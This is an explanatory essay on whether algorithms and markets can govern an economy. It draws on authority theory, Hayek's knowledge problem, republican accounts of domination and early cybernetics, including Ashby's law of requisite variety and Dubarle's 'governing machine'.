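# Whether algorithms can govern an economy, and what separates a tool from a system that governs

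## What separates a tool from something that governs?

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer procedures to direct or coordinate what people do. Tax offices use software to choose which returns to audit, social networks use it to sort posts, and taxi platforms use it to price rides. Economists had a related debate in the first half of the twentieth century over whether a government could plan production for a whole country or whether only market prices could coordinate it. Friedrich Hayek published the best-known case for prices in 1945. In the early 1970s, Chile's government tried using computers for planning in a project called Cybersyn. Large internet companies now run marketplaces in which software sets the prices, and Thornton and Danaher point out in *On the wisdom of algorithmic markets* that the companies often defend this practice in terms close to Hayek's.

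Could a system of prices or programs start directing people's choices instead of serving them, and could it become the authority over an entire economy? These questions are hard partly because "rule" has several meanings. When people complain that "the algorithm" or "the market" rules them, they may mean that it changes what they do, that it has the final say, or that others treat it as having a right to be followed. A system can greatly influence people without having the final say, and it can have the final say without having a right to it.

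### Tools, algorithms and steering

A tool serves a goal that its user has chosen, and the user can set the tool aside. With a kitchen scale, for example, the cook decides to bake, reads the weight, and is free to ignore it and go by eye.

An algorithm is a fixed or learned procedure that turns inputs into outputs. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher compares algorithms to recipes and notes that they don't need a computer, but he limits his argument to those that computers run, which is the usual sense of the word. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) describes two ways to make them. A programmer can specify what the machine should do under each condition, or have it learn from examples and, in effect, write its own instructions.

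Something can run on rules without governing anyone. Thornton and Danaher give the example of a baker who wants a minimum profit margin and calculates the price of bread from that margin and the cost of production. This calculation is an algorithm, but so is nearly every decision an official or a shopkeeper makes, so they call this sense of the term trivially broad. They narrow it to computer systems that collect data on a large scale, find patterns in it and often adjust their own workings. The narrower definition identifies a kind of technology but doesn't specify who has authority over whom. A program that analyses data from a runner's watch and suggests a training pace fits most of the definition, but it doesn't govern the runner.

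Effects on behaviour are no better as a test. A bridge that jams every weekday at eight makes commuters leave home earlier, try other roads, and even turn down jobs on the far side of the river. Few laws change their mornings as much, yet the jam is not an instruction that anyone could obey or defy. It only steers, meaning that it changes what people do in a regular way, whether or not anyone intends the change or claims a right to it. A supermarket that keeps the milk at the back of the shop also steers people, but on purpose.

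Scholars disagree about how much more than steering governing requires. Thornton and Danaher use "governance" as a catch-all for nudging, incentives, manipulation and control, which would include a supermarket's placement of its milk. *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) requires coordination based on rules. The coordination need not be intentional, but it must be stable enough for people to form expectations. This excludes a single traffic jam after an accident, and also the daily jam, because no rule produces it. Under Lazar's definition, the most demanding of the three, to govern is to settle the norms that make up an institution or a community, put them into practice and, where necessary, enforce them. The supermarket does not do this when it moves the milk, but it does, in a very small way, when it bans customers who photograph the price labels. Lazar's definition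 is the most useful for a question about rulers because it requires someone or something that lays down how others are to act.

### Two kinds of authority

Philosophers distinguish de facto authority from legitimate authority because people can ignore norms that formally exist and follow norms that nobody had the right to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a state as a de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey its commands, because many of them, or at least its officials, think it has a right to issue those commands. For programs and markets, a looser definition is more practical, under which a person or system has de facto authority when people follow its directions without deciding the matter afresh. For example, a man in a reflective vest who directs cars into a field at a village fair has de facto authority if drivers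 turn where he points without asking who appointed him. He would have it even if nobody had appointed him.

Legitimate authority is a right to direct others that gives them reason to comply. The encyclopedia's example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. If the body that enacts the limit has the authority to do so, drivers acquire a duty to obey it. On the common view, that duty comes from the limit's source and not its merits, so a driver who is sure that 60 would be just as safe still has the duty. Philosophers disagree about what confers the right to direct others, and the candidates include consent and public benefit.

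Experts also have a kind of authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, whereas a directive gives the person who receives it a reason to act. Many programs begin as advisers, like the doctor.

### Rules, prices and code

The sociologist A. Aneesh studied people in India who worked online on projects for American corporations. The work crossed continents and took place outside any single firm, so an ordinary chain of command could not have held it together. In *Global Labor* (2009), Aneesh concludes that the software through which the work passed did so, and compares this way of organising conduct with two older ones. A bureaucracy organises what people do by rules, a market by prices, and an "algocracy" by programmed design. A council that wants fewer cars in the town centre could use any of the three. It could forbid cars on weekdays, charge ten dollars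 to drive in, or install a barrier whose software opens it only for listed number plates.

Unlike the ban, the barrier does not let a driver disobey and take the consequences. An earlier paper by Aneesh, *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, describes a bank teller filling in a computer form. The teller cannot put the address where the phone number goes. No manager has to give an order or punish a mistake, because the form only lets the teller do the work as prescribed. The sociologist Max Weber held that rules work only if people accept them as rightful. Aneesh infers that authority of the form's kind does not need this legitimacy.

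Lazar approaches the same point from the opposite direction, with an imaginary virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis. Its software blocks every forbidden act, so nobody can steal or hit anyone. The city has no law to obey, since disobedience is impossible. But somebody chose which acts to block, and the residents can ask what gave the designers the right. The two arguments are compatible because Aneesh describes what power needs in order to work, while Lazar describes what would justify it. A system that doesn't need people's acceptance may need a justification even more, since people can no longer check its power by refusing.

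In practice the three modes overlap, as Danaher stresses, and an algocracy can operate inside a bureaucracy. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* describes an example from the US Social Security Administration, whose examiners must use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool when they first decide a disability claim. The program uses screens and required fields to lead them through the five-step evaluation set by regulation, then generates the document that becomes the agency's official explanation. The software doesn't change the legal standard, but if it closes off a line of analysis, that line never enters the record, and a court that later reviews the record has no basis for asking why it is missing.

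### One program, three arrangements

An invented example helps show when a tool starts to govern. Suppose a taxi company installs a program that computes fares. The formula is four dollars plus two dollars per kilometre, plus 25% of that total when waiting passengers outnumber free cars. A six-kilometre trip on a busy Friday night comes to 20 dollars.

In the first year, the figure appears on the driver's screen as a suggestion, and the driver types in whatever fare she likes. If she recognises the passenger as a nurse who rides home every Friday, she may charge 15 dollars. She uses the 20 dollars as information about demand, much as the patient uses the diagnosis as information about his health, and the program is her tool. But suppose that after a few months most drivers tap "accept" without looking. The program then has some de facto authority, although every driver is still free to type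 another number. One would have to look at the fares drivers actually charge to see this, because it would not appear in the company's rulebook.

In the second year the 20 dollars becomes the fare unless the driver presses a button within ten seconds. She can still overrule the figure every time, but doing nothing now sets the fare, where before it left the fare open. This raises the question of whether her silence can count as agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for consent by silence. Among them, everyone must understand that silence means consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, and dissent must not be prohibitively burdensome. Ten seconds in the middle of a junction may not meet the last condition. A two-minute window would make dissent easier without changing the formula.

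In the third year the fare is 20 dollars, and the company suspends for a week any driver who refuses to charge it. A disagreement over five dollars now puts a week's income at stake. The code that computes the fare is the same, character for character, as in the first year, and the same trip still yields 20. What the company has added is a rule and the power to lock a driver's account, and both lie outside the computation. A figure that used to inform the driver has become an order. (The company could also drop the penalty and delete the box in which drivers type a fare, which would put them in the bank teller's position. Uber's drivers, according to Thornton and Danaher, cannot adjust their fares either.)

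Engineers have a scale for something similar, the "levels of automation" listed by SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site. At level four the computer recommends one way to do a task; at level five it acts if the human approves; at level six it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts; and at level seven it acts and then informs the human. The taxi program is at level four in its first year and level six in its second. The third year doesn't properly fit any level, because the scale describes an operator who shares a task with a machine and has no step for suspending the operator. The terms human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which Danaher borrows from the debate over military drones, also need an addition, which is to specify which human is meant. By the third year the driver is out of the loop, while a manager who can switch the program off is still on it.

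### Five questions to put to any system

The taxi case suggests five provisional questions for sorting cases. They are not an established theory, and the answers do not add up to a score.

| Question | Fare suggested | Fare applies unless the driver objects | Fare fixed, refusers suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it pursue? | The driver's, where she finds the figure useful | Partly the driver's, partly the company's | The company's |
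| Do people follow its outputs without deciding afresh? | Some may, from habit | Many will, when busy | Nearly all |
| Can they refuse at a bearable cost? | Yes | Yes, if they have time to press the button | Only if they have other work |
| Can identifiable people change or stop it? | Yes, the managers | Yes, the managers | Yes, the managers |
| Is it accepted as having a right to direct? | It directs nobody | Unclear | Depends on what drivers think of the company's right to set fares |

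The first question must specify for whom. In the third year the program is still a good tool for the company. Lazar similarly argues that the software through which people now deal with one another usually exercises power only in the sense that it lets those who design or deploy it exercise power over others. Classifications can mislead when they leave out the person at the receiving end. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025), a framework for the use of AI in government, distinguishes governance "through" algorithms, where software carries out defined tasks under human supervision, from governance "by" algorithms, where much of the decision-making shifts to the system. It puts automated tax processing in the first group. That fairly describes how the tax office relates to its software, but the taxpayer who receives the bill is being directed in either case.

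Habit is one reason to answer yes to the second question, and Danaher gives another. Some systems rely on factors too complex for a human to follow, so a person fully entitled to review their output may be poorly equipped to second-guess it.

How much someone loses by refusing, the third question, depends partly on circumstances the company didn't create. A driver who also takes calls from a rival firm has a slow week, while one with a car loan and no other source of trips may lose the car. David Hume argued against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship against his will, who must obey the captain or jump into a stormy sea. Staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that people do make binding commitments to avoid terrible outcomes,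 as when they pay health insurance premiums. So the prospect of a large loss doesn't by itself void an agreement, but it does make compliance weak evidence that someone agreed.

The fourth question is about revocability, which is whether identifiable people can in practice change, overrule or stop a system without unbearable losses. The answer is the same across the table, and here the code itself can start to matter. The managers can read their formula and edit it. If they replaced it with a model that learned its fares from millions of trips, the driver's screen might look no different, but the managers could no longer say in advance what it would charge. Lazar holds that a system itself exercises power, alongside the people who use it, once its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and deployers can neither foresee nor control, as the fare model's would. Lazar's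 example is a chatbot trained on a list of principles that overlap, conflict and have no ranking, so that the model does most of the interpreting. This claim about control leaves open whether the model is morally responsible. Such unpredictable systems can still be easy to stop, since the maker can withdraw the chatbot and the managers can unplug the fare model.

The fifth question is about whether the people concerned accept that the right exists, which is separate from whether it does exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that a political body can be an effective authority without being a legitimate one. For example, every driver in town might believe that the company is entitled to fix the fares and still be mistaken.

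## Does a market govern the people who trade in it?

Nobody can edit the world price of tin the way a taxi company's managers can edit the formula that sets its fares. The price results from trades among people who have mostly never met, and mines, factories and shops all adjust to it. Admirers and critics of markets largely agree on this, but they disagree about whether people who live by such prices have no ruler or are subject to an unusual kind of rule.

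### Hayek's account of prices

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) begins with an imaginary planner who knows every resource, every technique and everybody's preferences. This planner faces only a problem of logic, which economists had already solved. Their solution is that the rate at which one material can replace another must be the same in every use. Suppose a tonne of tin does the work of two tonnes of aluminium in one factory but of only one tonne in another. The planner can move a tonne of tin from the second factory to the first, which frees two tonnes of aluminium there. The second factory needs one of them to replace its lost tin, and the other is left over. The planner repeats such swaps until no gain remains.

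Hayek objects that no such planner exists, because the facts never come together in one mind. Much of the knowledge that matters is about particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle this week or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Scientific experts have no advantage here, and statistics leave this knowledge out, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality. Thornton and Danaher sort this knowledge into three kinds. Some is dispersed among many people, some is tacit (a skilled baker can't fully write down how dough should feel), and some is subjective, because only the buyer knows how much she wants the bread. They add that some of it doesn't exist until competition gives somebody a reason to look for it. Together these claims make up the knowledge problem.

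The people on the spot, who would seem the right ones to decide, don't know enough either, since a factory manager who knows his own machines may know nothing about a mine collapse on another continent. Hayek's answer is the price mechanism, which he illustrates with tin. When a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, its price rises and its users economise. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the prices of those too, so the adjustment spreads to people who have never bought tin. Hardly any of them need to know what started it, or even whether demand rose or supply fell.

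Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soup maker can pack a portion in a tin can for 12 cents or in a carton for 13. After the mine collapse, the can costs 15 cents, so she switches to cartons. A solder manufacturer, who has no good substitute for tin, pays the higher price and carries on. The remaining tin goes to the user who would find it harder to do without, although neither has heard of the other.

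Hayek concedes that such adjustments are never perfect and that they work less well when prices are rigid. Thornton and Danaher add, as other economists had before them, that speculators can distort prices, and so can traders who copy one another instead of using what they know. Prices also reflect only the wants that people can pay for, so a hungry family without money has no effect on the price of soup. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) question the knowledge problem itself, because AI can turn some local know-how into data that a head office can use. Their argument concerns whether anyone could replace the market, which is a separate question from whether the market governs.

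### An order without a purpose

Hayek stresses that thousands of people save tin "without an order being issued". In later books he drew political conclusions from this. *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, from the 1970s, distinguishes an organisation, such as a firm, which somebody arranges for a purpose, from a spontaneous order, which forms when people follow general rules while pursuing their own aims. The market that connects firms and households is a spontaneous order, which Hayek called a "catallaxy", and it has no purpose of its own. He inferred that a grocer who goes bankrupt may be unlucky but can't accuse the market of injustice, because nobody assigned him his losses.

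In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek applied similar reasoning to coercion. He argued that one person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so that she must serve the coercer's ends to avoid something worse. Coercion therefore requires a person who coerces. Hayek held that a worker who takes a miserable job to avoid hunger is not coerced, even if only one employer will hire him. Yet he also held that the owner of the only spring in an oasis can coerce the settlers who need its water.

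The two cases are hard to distinguish. A wage may be as necessary to the hungry worker as water is to the settlers, and in both cases one person controls the supply. So even someone who accepts Hayek's definition can believe that actual markets involve a good deal of coercion. The definition rules out coercion by the price of labour, but not by an employer.

### Marx and impersonal domination

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx describes what happened to England's handloom weavers when the power loom arrived. They needed as many hours as before to make a piece of cloth, but the power loom needed about half as many, so the product of an hour at the handloom lost half its value. Nobody ordered the weavers to stop. Hayek could have told the same story as a success, in which the falling price of cloth conveyed information about a better technique to people who knew nothing of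 engineering.

Marx was interested in how the fall in price looks to the weavers. Mill owners, customers and weavers caused it together, but each experienced it as a fact about cloth, much as a farmer experiences a drought. In Marx's view, people in a market come under the control of movements among their own products. Hayek came close to agreeing when he wrote that people guided by prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". He thought this ignorance made the system economical, since nobody has to study the whole economy before buying a tin, whereas Marx saw a loss of control over something that people themselves do.

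William Clare Roberts, a political theorist, argues in *Marx's Inferno* (2017) that Marx was describing a form of domination as well as an illusion about where prices come from. Domination is the central idea of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that today owes most to Philip Pettit. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* (Schmidt 2020) quotes Pettit's 2012 definition, under which B dominates A in a choice to the extent that B has a power of interfering in it that A does not control. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave spends his days as he likes, but only because the master lets him. If freedom is just the absence of interference, it is hard to explain what the slave lacks.

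Power over another person is not domination if that person controls it. Schmidt gives the example of a friend who can visit you. You can shut the door before she comes in, ask her to leave once she is there, and call the police if she breaks in while you are on holiday. Domination is greater when more choices, or more important ones, are at stake, when it is easier to interfere in them, and when the victim has less control over that power.

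The weaver has none of these protections against the price of cloth. He depends on the decisions of many buyers and sellers whom he can't question, restrain or hold to account. Roberts calls this impersonal domination, and he thinks owners suffer it too, since a mill owner who pays far better wages than his rivals may lose his customers to them. However, Pettit's definition of domination refers to an agent or agency with a power to interfere, and a crowd of strangers who never confer doesn't seem to be either.

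### Lindblom's prison

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described a similar pressure on governments in his article "The Market as Prison" (1982). *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes his explanation of why no party doubles the minimum wage overnight or imposes the strictest possible environmental rules on industry. A government in a market society can't command firms to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. When a reform makes investment less attractive, unemployment and a sluggish economy follow automatically. Lindblom called these effects punishments, even though they can occur without anyone intending to punish.

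In a hypothetical small country, 100 firms each plan to build a factory with 200 jobs. They expect a return of 8% at home and 6% abroad. A proposed pollution rule would cut the return at home to 5%. Thirty of the firms can move easily, so if the rule passes they will build abroad, and the country will lose 6,000 planned jobs. A manager who approves of the rule has the same financial reason to leave as one who hates it. If ministers foresee this, they may drop the proposal before any firm moves, and no one will observe a threat or a punishment.

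The pressure depends partly on whether firms can leave. Farrelly points out that John Rawls, the influential theorist of justice, assumed a closed society, in which industry can't. Real societies have become less closed. *Mute Compulsion*, Søren Mau's thesis on the power of capital, notes that structural adjustment programmes in the 1980s made many low-income countries much more dependent on global markets. A large investor can also bargain in person. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland uses Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory, to illustrate what Lindblom called the privileged position of business. But that is an easier case than the thirty firms, because Musk is an identifiable person who can make demands, and the firms make none.

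Lindblom observed that democratic states have arisen only alongside markets, and he concluded that no market society can become fully democratic. "Prison" is a strong word for this because, as Farrelly notes, the pressure represses change without stopping it completely, and a government can still pass a reform whose benefits outweigh the losses. Some losses also aren't punishments in an interesting sense. If a wage law closes firms that can't afford the new wage, the closures are one of the law's real drawbacks, which voters would want to know about. The thirty firms support Lindblom better, because they could comply with the pollution rule and still make 5%. They leave because they can make 6% elsewhere, and the voters have no say in that figure.

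### Cohen's locked room

The thirty firms together produce this result even if none of them wants it. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, described a case in which each member of a group has an option that the group as a whole lacks. Ten people are in a room with one locked door and one key. Any of them can pick up the key and leave, but the door lets only one person through before it closes for good. Cohen assumes that nobody leaves.

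Each of the ten people is free to leave, since nobody would stop them, but no two of them can both leave. These claims are consistent because the first considers each person leaving while the others stay. Each person being able to leave therefore doesn't mean that all ten can leave together.

Cohen rejected the argument that workers under capitalism are free because any of them can save up and start a business. He granted that any of them can, but an economy has room for only so many shopkeepers, so each worker's chance depends on most of the others not taking theirs. He concluded that workers are collectively unfree even though each is free to leave the working class.

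John Gray, who believed that capitalist institutions best promote freedom, replied in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (1988). One of his counterexamples is a telephone network. The lines can't carry calls from all subscribers at once, so each subscriber's freedom to call depends on most of the others not calling. If Cohen's reasoning shows that workers are unfree, it seems to show that telephone subscribers are unfree too, yet nobody considers subscribers an oppressed group.

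Schmidt avoids this problem by looking at the power individuals have over one another instead of treating freedom as a property of groups. In the locked room, any of the other nine people can imprison you for life by walking through the door, and you can prevent this only by doing the same to them. Having that power over you is domination, even if all nine are kind. Another telephone subscriber, by contrast, has almost no power over your call.

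The philosopher Matthew Kramer offers a rival explanation, that the prisoners are less free because they can leave only by doing something terrible to the rest. To test this, Schmidt imagines an innocent person locked up with nine criminals who deserve their sentences. The innocent prisoner would do no wrong by leaving and shutting them in, but must first wait two hours, during which any of the nine could leave and shut the innocent prisoner in for life. Schmidt's explanation fits this case better than Kramer's because the innocent prisoner still depends on the others, even though leaving would not wrong them.

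A buyer in a large competitive market is more like a telephone subscriber than a prisoner, because one soup maker's order hardly changes the price of tin. Schmidt also accepts that the room is an imperfect model of the working class, because a worker who opens a shop doesn't lock the others in. He thinks workers are unfree mainly because employers have power over them, and because anyone trying to move up depends on university admissions officers, scholarship foundations and future employers, whose decisions they can't control.

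But part of Schmidt's answer to Gray is that telephone subscribers are bad at acting together. The thirty firms don't need to coordinate, because the pollution rule gives them all the same reason to leave at the same time. A minister may then face a large and predictable power even though no single firm has much of it.

### Does domination need a dominator?

Some critics think republicans can't accept markets at all. In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor (2013) reports the philosopher Gerald Gaus's charge that if a mere potential to interfere is enough for domination, republicans must oppose market competition and the inequalities that often come with it. Pettit rejects this, and in "Freedom in the Market" (2006) he cites with approval Adam Smith's belief that markets can reduce dependency. Smith compared a lord's retainer, who must please the lord, with a tradesman who has hundreds of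 customers and need not please any particular one.

Pettit also compares the distribution of property to the natural environment. If it results from many exchanges that nobody coordinated, it may limit what people can do, as a mountain range does, but it doesn't dominate them. Poverty remains a republican concern because it makes poor people vulnerable to domination by others.

Taylor is more enthusiastic about markets than Pettit is, and argues that competition restrains market power and, in the limit, eliminates it. For example, if a worker could start an identical job across the street tomorrow, her employer's threat to dismiss her would have little force.

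In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis (2020) argues that even perfect competition would leave the main problem in place, because it is compatible with great inequality of wealth. A worker may choose between employers, but if she owns nothing she can't choose to do without one. Even if she loves cooking and has found a decent boss, she can cook only as long as somebody who owns a kitchen can profit from it. Vrousalis compares her to a wife in a patriarchal society who acts freely only because her benevolent husband permits it.

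Vrousalis does not object to prices as such, because he thinks a price can inform people without giving anyone power over them. He imagines two bosses, Bill and Rosa, who both tell a cook to make an omelette with mushrooms and not tomatoes. Bill runs an ordinary firm, so the cook knows she may get a raise for obeying or lose her job for refusing. Rosa works under a scheme devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which firms compete for profit but taxes then equalise what people end up with. The cook learns from Rosa's instruction only that tomatoes are scarcer and that using them would waste resources.

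Hayek would doubt that the two functions can be separated so easily. He wanted inducements as well as information, and people may not look for half-empty ships if they can't keep what they earn from finding them. Carens relies on moral incentives to motivate them instead. If those proved too weak, the price system would depend partly on the threat in Bill's instruction, and a defender of markets would have to justify that threat instead of describing prices as mere signals.

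Vrousalis uses another hypothetical prison, named after Hayek's catallaxy, to explain who does the dominating. It holds 990 prisoners and 10 guards. Now and then a prisoner finds a loophole and becomes a guard, but the guards remain at about 1% of the population, a proportion nobody planned. Each guard enforces discipline out of self-interest, so they need no common plan. Vrousalis concludes that capitalists, too, can hold power over workers collectively without acting as a group.

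The example is persuasive against the view that a class can dominate only by conspiring, but it doesn't show that a structure can dominate, and Vrousalis denies that it can. He argues that structural domination has three parties: the one who dominates, the one who is dominated, and a "regulator" that keeps the relation in place. Under capitalism, the capitalist dominates the worker, and the regulator is chiefly the state, which enforces property rights. On this view, saying that the structure itself dominates confuses what makes a power possible with whoever holds it. Vrousalis also denies that constraints on the powerful make them victims, since a guard who has to follow the prison's routine is still a guard. This contradicts Roberts, who holds that the mill owner and the weaver are both subject to the market.

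Several other participants also include agents in their accounts of domination. Cicerchia (2022), in *Structural domination in the labor market*, agrees with critics that the republican principle covers too little, but thinks that an account without agency might fail to explain how domination reproduces itself. *Domination and Agency in Capitalism*, a response to Mau, likewise accepts that capital imposes anonymous constraints and calls for an account of actors as well. So the narrower disagreement between Pettit and Vrousalis is about whether owning the means by which others earn a living gives a person too much uncontrolled power, not whether a price can dominate anyone. The answer depends a great deal on what workers can fall back on.

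One weakness in Pettit's comparison with nature is that, unlike a mountain range, the distribution of property depends on courts and police to uphold it, and lawmakers could change it. Once people know what the property rules lead to, keeping them is a choice. A republican can reply that this choice doesn't dominate anyone as long as citizens control the lawmakers. But Lindblom thought markets weaken that control. If fear of losing investment keeps property reform off the agenda, citizens have less control over the rules than the republican assumes.

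### Where the authority lies

Markets steer people by any account, but prices alone do not give markets de facto authority. The soup maker compares the prices of tin and cartons and decides, whereas drivers at a village fair turn where the man in the vest points without thinking about it. Prices don't govern in Lazar's sense either, because they neither set norms nor enforce them. Legislatures and courts do that for the market as a whole when they define property and uphold contracts, and employers do it inside their firms. When Bill tells the cook to use mushrooms and she obeys out of habit or fear, she is following a person who owes his position to the market and the law.

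A market comes closer to having the final say. The weaver cannot appeal to anyone against the price of cloth. Lawmakers can cap a price or rewrite the property rules behind it, though a cap hides the scarcity that a higher price would reveal. They can also pass the pollution rule if they accept the loss of 6,000 jobs. Strictly speaking, parliament still decides, and the firms' expected departure only affects the consequences of its decision. But if those consequences are so bad that no party would accept them, parliament's right to decide means little in practice.

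Hayek shows that people generally benefit when they respond to prices. This is a reason to keep markets and often a reason to buy the cheaper material, but nothing in his argument makes following prices a duty. A soup maker who keeps buying expensive tins from an old friend will lose money, but she wrongs nobody by ignoring the price.

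## What did cybernetics say about machines that steer a society?

In the 1940s a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists began to study systems that work toward a goal, such as a gun that tracks an aircraft or a body that keeps its temperature steady. These systems differ from a market, where a rise in the price of tin makes people save tin although nobody has that goal. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named this field of study in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Later that year, a French friar asked in a newspaper whether a machine of this kind could govern a country.

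### Control by feedback

A householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, starts the boiler when it drops below 20 and stops it when the room is warm again. This is called feedback, which means that information about a system's results returns to the part that decides its next action. Somebody or something has to set the target, measure the result and act on it. A cook who tastes the soup and adds salt does all three, while a thermostat only measures and acts because the householder sets the target.

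In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby assumed that something outside the regulator has already chosen its target. He then showed that if a regulator can cancel every disturbance, whoever sets its target has complete control over the result. A better thermostat therefore gives more power over the house to whoever sets the dial, not to the thermostat itself. If the landlord keeps the dial locked, the landlord gains that power, and the tenant may resent it.

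Anyone inside a feedback loop both controls the other parts and is controlled by them. Suppose a warehouse manager wants 100 parcels packed per hour. She raises the hourly bonus by a dollar after any week below 100 and cuts it by a dollar after any week above. The bonus affects how fast the packers work, which in turn affects the bonus. Packers who notice the rule can raise their pay by packing 95 an hour for a few weeks. But only the manager can change the target, so she has the final say even though the influence runs both ways.

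Feedback also has a built-in weakness. Ashby gives the example of a heated water bath, whose thermostat can't react to a person approaching with a cold flask until the water cools. A regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because the smaller it keeps those errors, the less information it receives. It works by allowing small errors and using them to prevent large ones. Similarly, a government that learns of a bread shortage from empty shelves can act only after some people have gone without.

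### How many responses does a regulator need?

Suppose the wind can leave the hour hand of a church clock at any of the 12 hours, and the keeper wants it at 12. He can see the hand, but he can pull his lever only once, to turn it back zero, one or two hours. If the hand is at 12, 1 or 2, he can bring it to 12. If it is at 3, 4 or 5, he can't reach 12, but he can bring it to 3. Likewise, he can bring it to 6 from 6, 7 or 8, and to 9 from 9, 10 or 11. With three responses to 12 disturbances, he can limit the outcomes to four, but no fewer.

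This is an instance of Ashby's law of requisite variety, in which "variety" means the number of different states something can take. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances never produces the same outcome. With three responses, the keeper can therefore bring about any one outcome for at most three of the 12 disturbances, so at least four outcomes remain. In general, with *r* possible disturbances and *c* possible responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain. To get the hand to 12 every time, the keeper would need 12 responses.

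The assumption often fails in practice, which makes the regulator's job easier. A factory with a month's stock of spare parts suffers no harm whether a delivery is one day late or ten, so the two disturbances have the same effect without anyone doing anything. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, calls this buffering. If each outcome could result from two different disturbances under any given response, the minimum would fall from four to 12/(3 × 2), or two.

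The proof relies on counting, so no invention can overturn the law, but a machine can satisfy it by providing more responses or carrying more information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they can bring him 576,000 bits, less than 6% of what he would need to counter every move.

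Ashby applied his law of requisite variety to dictators as well. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power", and added that this remained to be tested. A dictator can add responses by appointing officials, who then make many of the decisions. He can also reduce the variety he faces, for example with a curfew that makes every street look the same at night. So the law limits how finely one person can regulate a country, but one person can still dominate it, because threatening everybody with prison takes very few responses.

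The general's difficulty is similar to that of Hayek's planner, but Ashby's limit concerns the amount of information, not whether people can put what they know into words. Thornton and Danaher note that some people once saw computing as a way around the knowledge problem. That hope is part of the long debate over socialist planning.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant concluded that regulation requires building a model, which designers had treated as optional. Their conclusion seems to bear directly on governing an economy.

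Conant and Ashby's proof applies to a greenhouse. On hot days the gardener opens the vents, which keeps the greenhouse at 20 degrees. On seven cold days in ten she runs the heater, which also keeps it at 20 degrees. On the other cold days she leaves the heater off, and the temperature drops to 10. Conant and Ashby measure this variation in temperature by its entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. They call regulation successful when the entropy is as low as possible. If the gardener runs the heater on every cold day, the entropy falls to zero.

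The general argument is similar. Suppose a regulator uses two responses to the same state of the system, and they lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given state lead to the same outcome, and the designer can keep one and discard the rest, which leaves a fixed rule with one response for each state. The gardener's record of vents and heaters is then a record of the weather in another notation, and in this sense her rule is a "model" of the weather.

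This is a much weaker kind of model than an economist's, since a two-line rule qualifies even if it can't forecast or explain anything. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, because Conant and Ashby accept that a needlessly complicated one could do equally well without being a model. Success means only that the results are constant. By that measure, a greenhouse that stayed at 10 degrees would do as well as one that stayed at 20, even if the cold killed all the tomatoes.

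The theorem also assumes that the system's states occur with stable frequencies, or with frequencies that change slowly. Economies can violate this assumption because people react to the policies they expect. Shopkeepers who expect a price cap, for example, may hide their stock before it takes effect. Holding an economic result steady does require responses that fit the economy's condition, but Conant and Ashby didn't prove that a government could find such responses, or that one with a detailed computer model would govern well.

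### Dubarle's governing machine

The friar was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican who wrote about science for the newspaper *Le Monde*. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, describes his article of 28 December 1948 as the first exposition of cybernetics. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on production and markets and work out how the situation was likely to develop, given people's average psychology. A larger version might cover all of a state's political decisions. He called it a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine. In the French text, which Pièces et main d’œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, he proposes it for economic phenomena and for shifts in public opinion. (The English version that Wiener later quoted leaves out the economic phenomena.)

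Dubarle compared government to a game with many players. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one coordinating all the others. It could then make any other player choose between ruin and cooperating with its plan. This would not require violence, because the moves open to the other players would be enough to make refusal ruinous.

He doubted that the machine would come soon. The volume of information was one obstacle, but he thought unstable predictions were a worse one, because people react to results and so change the rules of the game during play. His example was the 1948 American election, in which the Gallup poll wrongly predicted Harry Truman's defeat. He saw only two ways to make such a game stable. Either most of the players remain ignorant and a skilled player exploits them, or they willingly leave the decisions to a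 privileged few.

Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He thought the real danger was that one person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders could even gain such control without the machines, by adopting techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them.

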